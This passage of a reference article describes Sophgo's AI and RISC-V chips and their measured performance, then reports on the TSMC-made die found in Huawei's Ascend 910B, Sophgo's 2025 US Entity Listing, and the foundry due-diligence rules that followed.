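| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00 GB | 21 tokens per second | 16.8 tokens per second |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.39 GB | 12 tokens per second | 9.8 tokens per second |

The vendor took these measurements itself, but they are plausible because all three come to about 80% of the ceiling. Even the slowest is faster than most people read.

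Memory bandwidth limits the BM1684X, as it did the BM1680. Generating text with the 9-billion-weight model uses about 180 billion operations per second, roughly 1% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The BM1684X's bandwidth is lower than the BM1680's, but with 4-bit weights it can fetch about six times as many weights per second as the BM1680 could with FP32 weights.

### Smaller chips and a larger one

The BM1688, released in 2023, is for sites with fewer cameras. It has eight ARM cores at 1.6 GHz and can decode and analyse 16 high-definition streams, half as many as the BM1684X, according to the specifications Electronics Lab published for a Banana Pi board. It adds a 4-bit integer format, INT4, and can receive images directly from two 8-megapixel cameras.

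The CV series consists mostly of chips that go inside cameras. Sophgo's history lists the CV183 in 2020, the CV182 in 2021, the CV181 and CV180 in 2022, and the CV186 in 2023. The company's product list describes several of its small vision processors as suited to 5-megapixel video, and rates the larger CV186AH for analysing eight high-definition streams. The SG2000, another small vision chip, has 512 MB of built-in memory and a peak of 0.5 TOPS at INT8, one sixty-fourth of the BM1684X's, according to *SOPHGO SG2000*, a page from the open-source operating system project Apache NuttX.

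In 2024, Sophgo returned to training chips with the BM1690, after Bitmain had given up training with the BM1684. Sophgo says the BM1690 can both train and run large models, but its company history gives no speed or memory figures for the chip. Sophgo's *BMNN SDK* page advertises a server, the SGM7-40, in which a single card can run a language model with 70 billion weights, but it does not name the card's chip. Even at 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up 35 GB, more than six times as much as the largest model in the BM1684X tests. In the 2025 entry of its history, Sophgo announced that a second training chip, a fifth-generation edge processor and the CV184 series were coming soon.

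### Server processors

Independent researchers have tested Sophgo's server processors much more thoroughly than its accelerators. The SG2042 (2023) and SG2044 (2025) are general-purpose 64-core processors based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone can use without paying for a licence. *Is RISC-V ready for HPC prime-time* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found that an SG2042 core was five to ten times as fast as its nearest widely available RISC-V rival, but that Intel-compatible server processors were four to eight times as fast as the SG2042 on work spread over many cores. *Performance characterisation of the 64-core SG2042 RISC-V CPU for HPC* (Brown and Jamieson, 2024) found that its memory system was a bottleneck. The SG2044 has 32 memory channels instead of four. *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (Brown, 2025), which used a machine that Sophgo made available, found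 the SG2044 1.5 to 4.9 times as fast as the SG2042 with all 64 cores busy, but at most 1.3 times as fast with one. *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (Venieri, Madella and colleagues, 2026) compared the SG2044, which TSMC makes on a 12 nm process, with two-processor Intel and Nvidia systems. The SG2044 was 8 to 15 times slower on several tasks, but drew only about 95 watts, against roughly 1,000 for the Intel system and 500 for Nvidia's. When each system used 64 cores to generate text with a 20-billion-weight language model, the SG2044 produced 17.4 tokens per second, compared with 14.0 for Intel's and 50.9 for Nvidia's. It also used the least energy per token, although the 64-core limit favoured it by leaving more than half of the Nvidia system's 144 cores idle.

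## The TSMC-made die in Huawei's processor and the US Entity Listing (2024–2026)

In October 2024 the foundry TSMC stopped shipping chips to Sophgo after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei AI processor. Unnamed sources told reporters that the die matched one Sophgo had ordered. In January 2025 the United States put Sophgo on its Entity List. Suppliers need a US licence to send listed companies anything under US jurisdiction.

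### Why Huawei could not buy the die

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, according to Taiwan News. TSMC could still supply Huawei at first because US export law did not yet cover most chips made in Taiwan. In 2020 the Commerce Department extended its controls on Huawei to foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of US technology or software, including chips from factories that depend on American machines, as TSMC's do. *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, a Reuters report by Freifeld and Potkin (2024), states that TSMC had made chips for Huawei's Ascend line of AI processors before the 2020 change. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

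A separate control depends on a chip's speed, whoever the buyer is. Since October 2022, chips above a set performance level have needed a licence to go to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, tightened the limits in 2023. Sophgo could still lawfully order slower chips from TSMC, but TSMC relied heavily on its customers' descriptions to know how fast a chip would be.

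### The teardown and the denials

On 9 October 2024 TechInsights reported on a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training neural networks, according to Asia Times. The card's processor was an Ascend 910B, which holds several dies in one package. Huawei released the 910B in 2022, two years after TSMC says it stopped supplying the company.

TSMC notified the US government in the first half of October and halted shipments to a customer at about the same time. On 18 October the news site The Information reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether TSMC had supplied Huawei, directly or indirectly. TSMC replied that it was not aware of being under investigation. On 26 October The Information named Sophgo as the customer, and two people familiar with the matter told Reuters the same.

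The evidence for each part of this account differs in strength.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| TSMC made a die inside an Ascend 910B | TechInsights' teardown, as an unnamed source described it to Reuters |
| TSMC contacted the US government | TSMC's own statement |
| TSMC halted shipments to a customer | An unnamed Taiwanese official |
| The customer was Sophgo, which had ordered matching chips | Two unnamed people, speaking to Reuters |
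| How the die reached Huawei | Not established |

Sophgo responded on 27 October that it had "never engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei". It said the US investigation had nothing to do with it, and that it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Bitmain denied any involvement the next day. Huawei said TSMC had not made chips for it since the 2020 restrictions. In the passages Asia Times quoted, Sophgo did not address whether it had ordered the matching design.

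### How the die might have reached Huawei

Huawei might have used old stock from before September 2020, which would fit the companies' denials but would not explain why the die matched a Sophgo order. A middleman might also have bought chips from Sophgo and resold them, but Huawei could hardly have used a chip that Sophgo had designed for its own products, because engineers design a multi-die processor around specific dies.

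If the sources are right about the match, the most likely explanation is that someone sent TSMC a Huawei design under Sophgo's name. The match does not show who arranged this, who paid, or who at Sophgo knew about it.

In an August 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo Huawei's "front company" and stated as fact that it had diverted the dies. His source was the research firm SemiAnalysis, not a court ruling or a finding by an export-control agency.

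Asia Times also relayed Chinese press reports of older links to Huawei. A Bitmain unit had worked with Huawei in 2018 on a bitcoin wallet for phones, and in 2019 Zhan had hired a former Huawei employee, Li Qi, as Sophgo's legal representative. Li left in 2021. These links are weak evidence about chip orders that, according to Moolenaar, date from 2023 and 2024.

### Nearly three million dies

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. His figure is an outside estimate. Moolenaar's letter cites SemiAnalysis as putting the value of the wafers TSMC made for Sophgo at roughly $500 million, or about $170 for each of three million dies. If a wafer cost about $10,000, that would mean about 60 working dies per wafer, which is realistic for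 a large AI chip. The two figures are therefore consistent, though both could be wrong.

The Ascend 910B needs one compute die, but its successor, the 910C, needs two, so three million dies would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs. Some packages also fail during assembly. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the compute die, and the United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024.

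Even so, the stock would be large compared with what Huawei could make without TSMC. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 Ascend chips in China in 2025, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). At that rate, Huawei would need more than seven years to make 1.5 million processors.

### The Entity List rule

The United States first responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), published and effective on 16 January 2025, then added 16 companies, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Eight have Sophgo or Sophon in their names or aliases, but Bitmain is not among the 16.

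BIS wrote that the companies were helping to develop advanced chips that further China's weapons programmes and "high-tech surveillance applications". It added that they supplied Chinese public-security bodies and posed "a risk of diversion to Huawei". Reuters had found police tenders for Sophgo and Bitmain chips, which is consistent with the statement about public-security bodies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not find that Sophgo had diverted the die, and its published reasons do not mention TSMC. BIS did not need a finding of diversion, because the legal test is "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The BIS press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) also said the companies were acting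 "at the behest of Beijing", but the reasons in the rule do not include that charge.

Some press reports give a higher total because they also count a second rule, in which BIS listed 11 other Chinese firms, including the AI developer Zhipu AI. Freifeld (2025), in *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*, counted 27 new entries, 25 in China and two in Singapore.

### A new Sophgo order at TSMC

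BIS attached "footnote 4" to all 16 entries, which extends the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods. The requirement could therefore apply if Sophgo asked TSMC to make another batch of a 12 nm camera chip. An ordinary Entity Listing might not stop that order, since TSMC would be sending a Taiwanese product to China.

Under footnote 4, TSMC needs a licence if it makes the chip with US technology, which includes the machines in its factory, and knows that a company with the footnote is a party to the deal. Both conditions hold here, so it needs one. BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave a strong reason to approve it.

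Before the listing, Sophgo could order any chip below the performance limits. Since then, TSMC has needed a licence to make any chip for the company, even a half-TOPS camera processor. Sophgo's American suppliers also need one to provide it with design software or updates.

Sophgo could not get around the listing by ordering through its Singapore company, which BIS also listed, or through an unlisted middleman if TSMC knew the chips were for Sophgo. It is less certain whether an unlisted subsidiary could order them. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List controls to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November as part of a trade agreement with China, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)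 prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even if the ownership rule were in force, it would not cover Bitmain merely because Zhan holds shares in both Bitmain and Sophgo, as Zhan is not among the 16 listed entities either.

### The foundry due-diligence rule

The listing affects only known companies. With it, BIS issued a second measure to stop foundries from making restricted chips for customers who lie about them.

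Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that this test was too lax, because some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance limits. Customers could also misstate a chip's speed, or have another company combine slower dies into a faster package. A foundry might not be able to check, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the design files.

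The new rule relies on facts that are easier to verify. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if one of these conditions holds:

- The designer is on an approved list, or meets BIS's criteria for an "authorized" designer, and attests that the chip is below the performance limit.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo such as China, and verifies the transistor count.
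- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the count.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. Suppose a customer orders a 7 nm die with 25 billion transistors and plans to put two in one processor. The old warning sign would not have applied to the die. Under the new rule, the foundry has to presume that the die is restricted, and the finished package, at 50 billion transistors, is over the limit. If an unapproved company does the packaging and the designer has no approval or authorisation, the foundry cannot overcome the presumption.

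### The dispute over whether the rule still applied

A presumption that a chip is restricted has little effect unless restricted chips need a licence for their destination. BIS relied on another regulation from the same week, the AI Diffusion Rule, to require licences worldwide. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working "in tandem". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

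Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter of 17 July 2026 that this had left the foundry rule without the licence requirement that made it effective. In an August letter, Moolenaar instead called the situation ambiguous, said that TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule as far as his committee knew, and asked BIS to confirm that it still applied. Alper reported for Reuters that Commerce did not respond to a request for comment on Moolenaar's letter.

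The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given mixed signals about whether the foundry rule still applied. In a rule of April 2026, it moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval to 31 December, which it had little reason to do if the foundry rule was no longer in effect. But its guidance of 31 May did not deal with foundries, as Warren pointed out. The guidance confirmed only that foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, Macau and the other embargoed countries still needed licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

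Both letters cite the Huawei case, but the disputed gap would not have let TSMC fill an order that Sophgo placed openly. The older licence requirements covered Sophgo because it has its headquarters in China, and the Entity Listing covered it too. The gap concerned designers headquartered outside China, such as a Singapore company secretly buying for Huawei.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption. It also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

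Designers that are based or have a parent company in China, certain other restricted countries or those five can no longer rely on a transistor count. Their only route is to become an approved or authorised designer, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) likewise describes the change as narrowing the foundry rule. It is less clear how much the presumption still matters for designers in other countries, because BIS abolished the worldwide licence requirement at the same time.

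### A possible fine for TSMC

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. SemiAnalysis put the value of the wafers at $500 million, which would make the maximum fine $1 billion. BIS can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the rules, so TSMC could be liable even if a customer deceived it.

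In August 2026 Moolenaar still described the penalty as "potential". The eventual fine could be far below the maximum. Morales (2026), in *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*, reported that the German company Bosch would pay half the value of the goods and software it had sold to Huawei. At the same proportion, TSMC would pay about $250 million. BIS also considers whether a company reported the problem itself, and TSMC had contacted the US government in October 2024.

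### Sophgo after the listing

The Entity Listing restricts what Sophgo can receive, but it does not stop the company from selling customers in China the chips it already has. Sophgo has continued to develop products, including the SG2044 server processor and its compiler for language models.

The SG2044's release does not show that TSMC resumed work for Sophgo, because Sophgo could have received the first chips before the halt in October 2024. TSMC makes the processor, and any production for Sophgo after 16 January 2025 would have needed a licence. The compiler tests are not evidence of recent manufacturing either, since they used the older BM1684X.

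For new chips, Sophgo's main alternative to TSMC is a Chinese foundry. Footnote 4 also covers Chinese factories that use American machines, though Washington has less power to enforce it there. Capacity is another obstacle for the most advanced designs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's largest foundry, could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Sophgo would have to compete for that capacity with Huawei, which makes its Ascend dies there.

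Sophgo can ask the US government to remove it from the Entity List. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury controls the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Sophgo did not respond when Reuters asked it for comment in August 2026.
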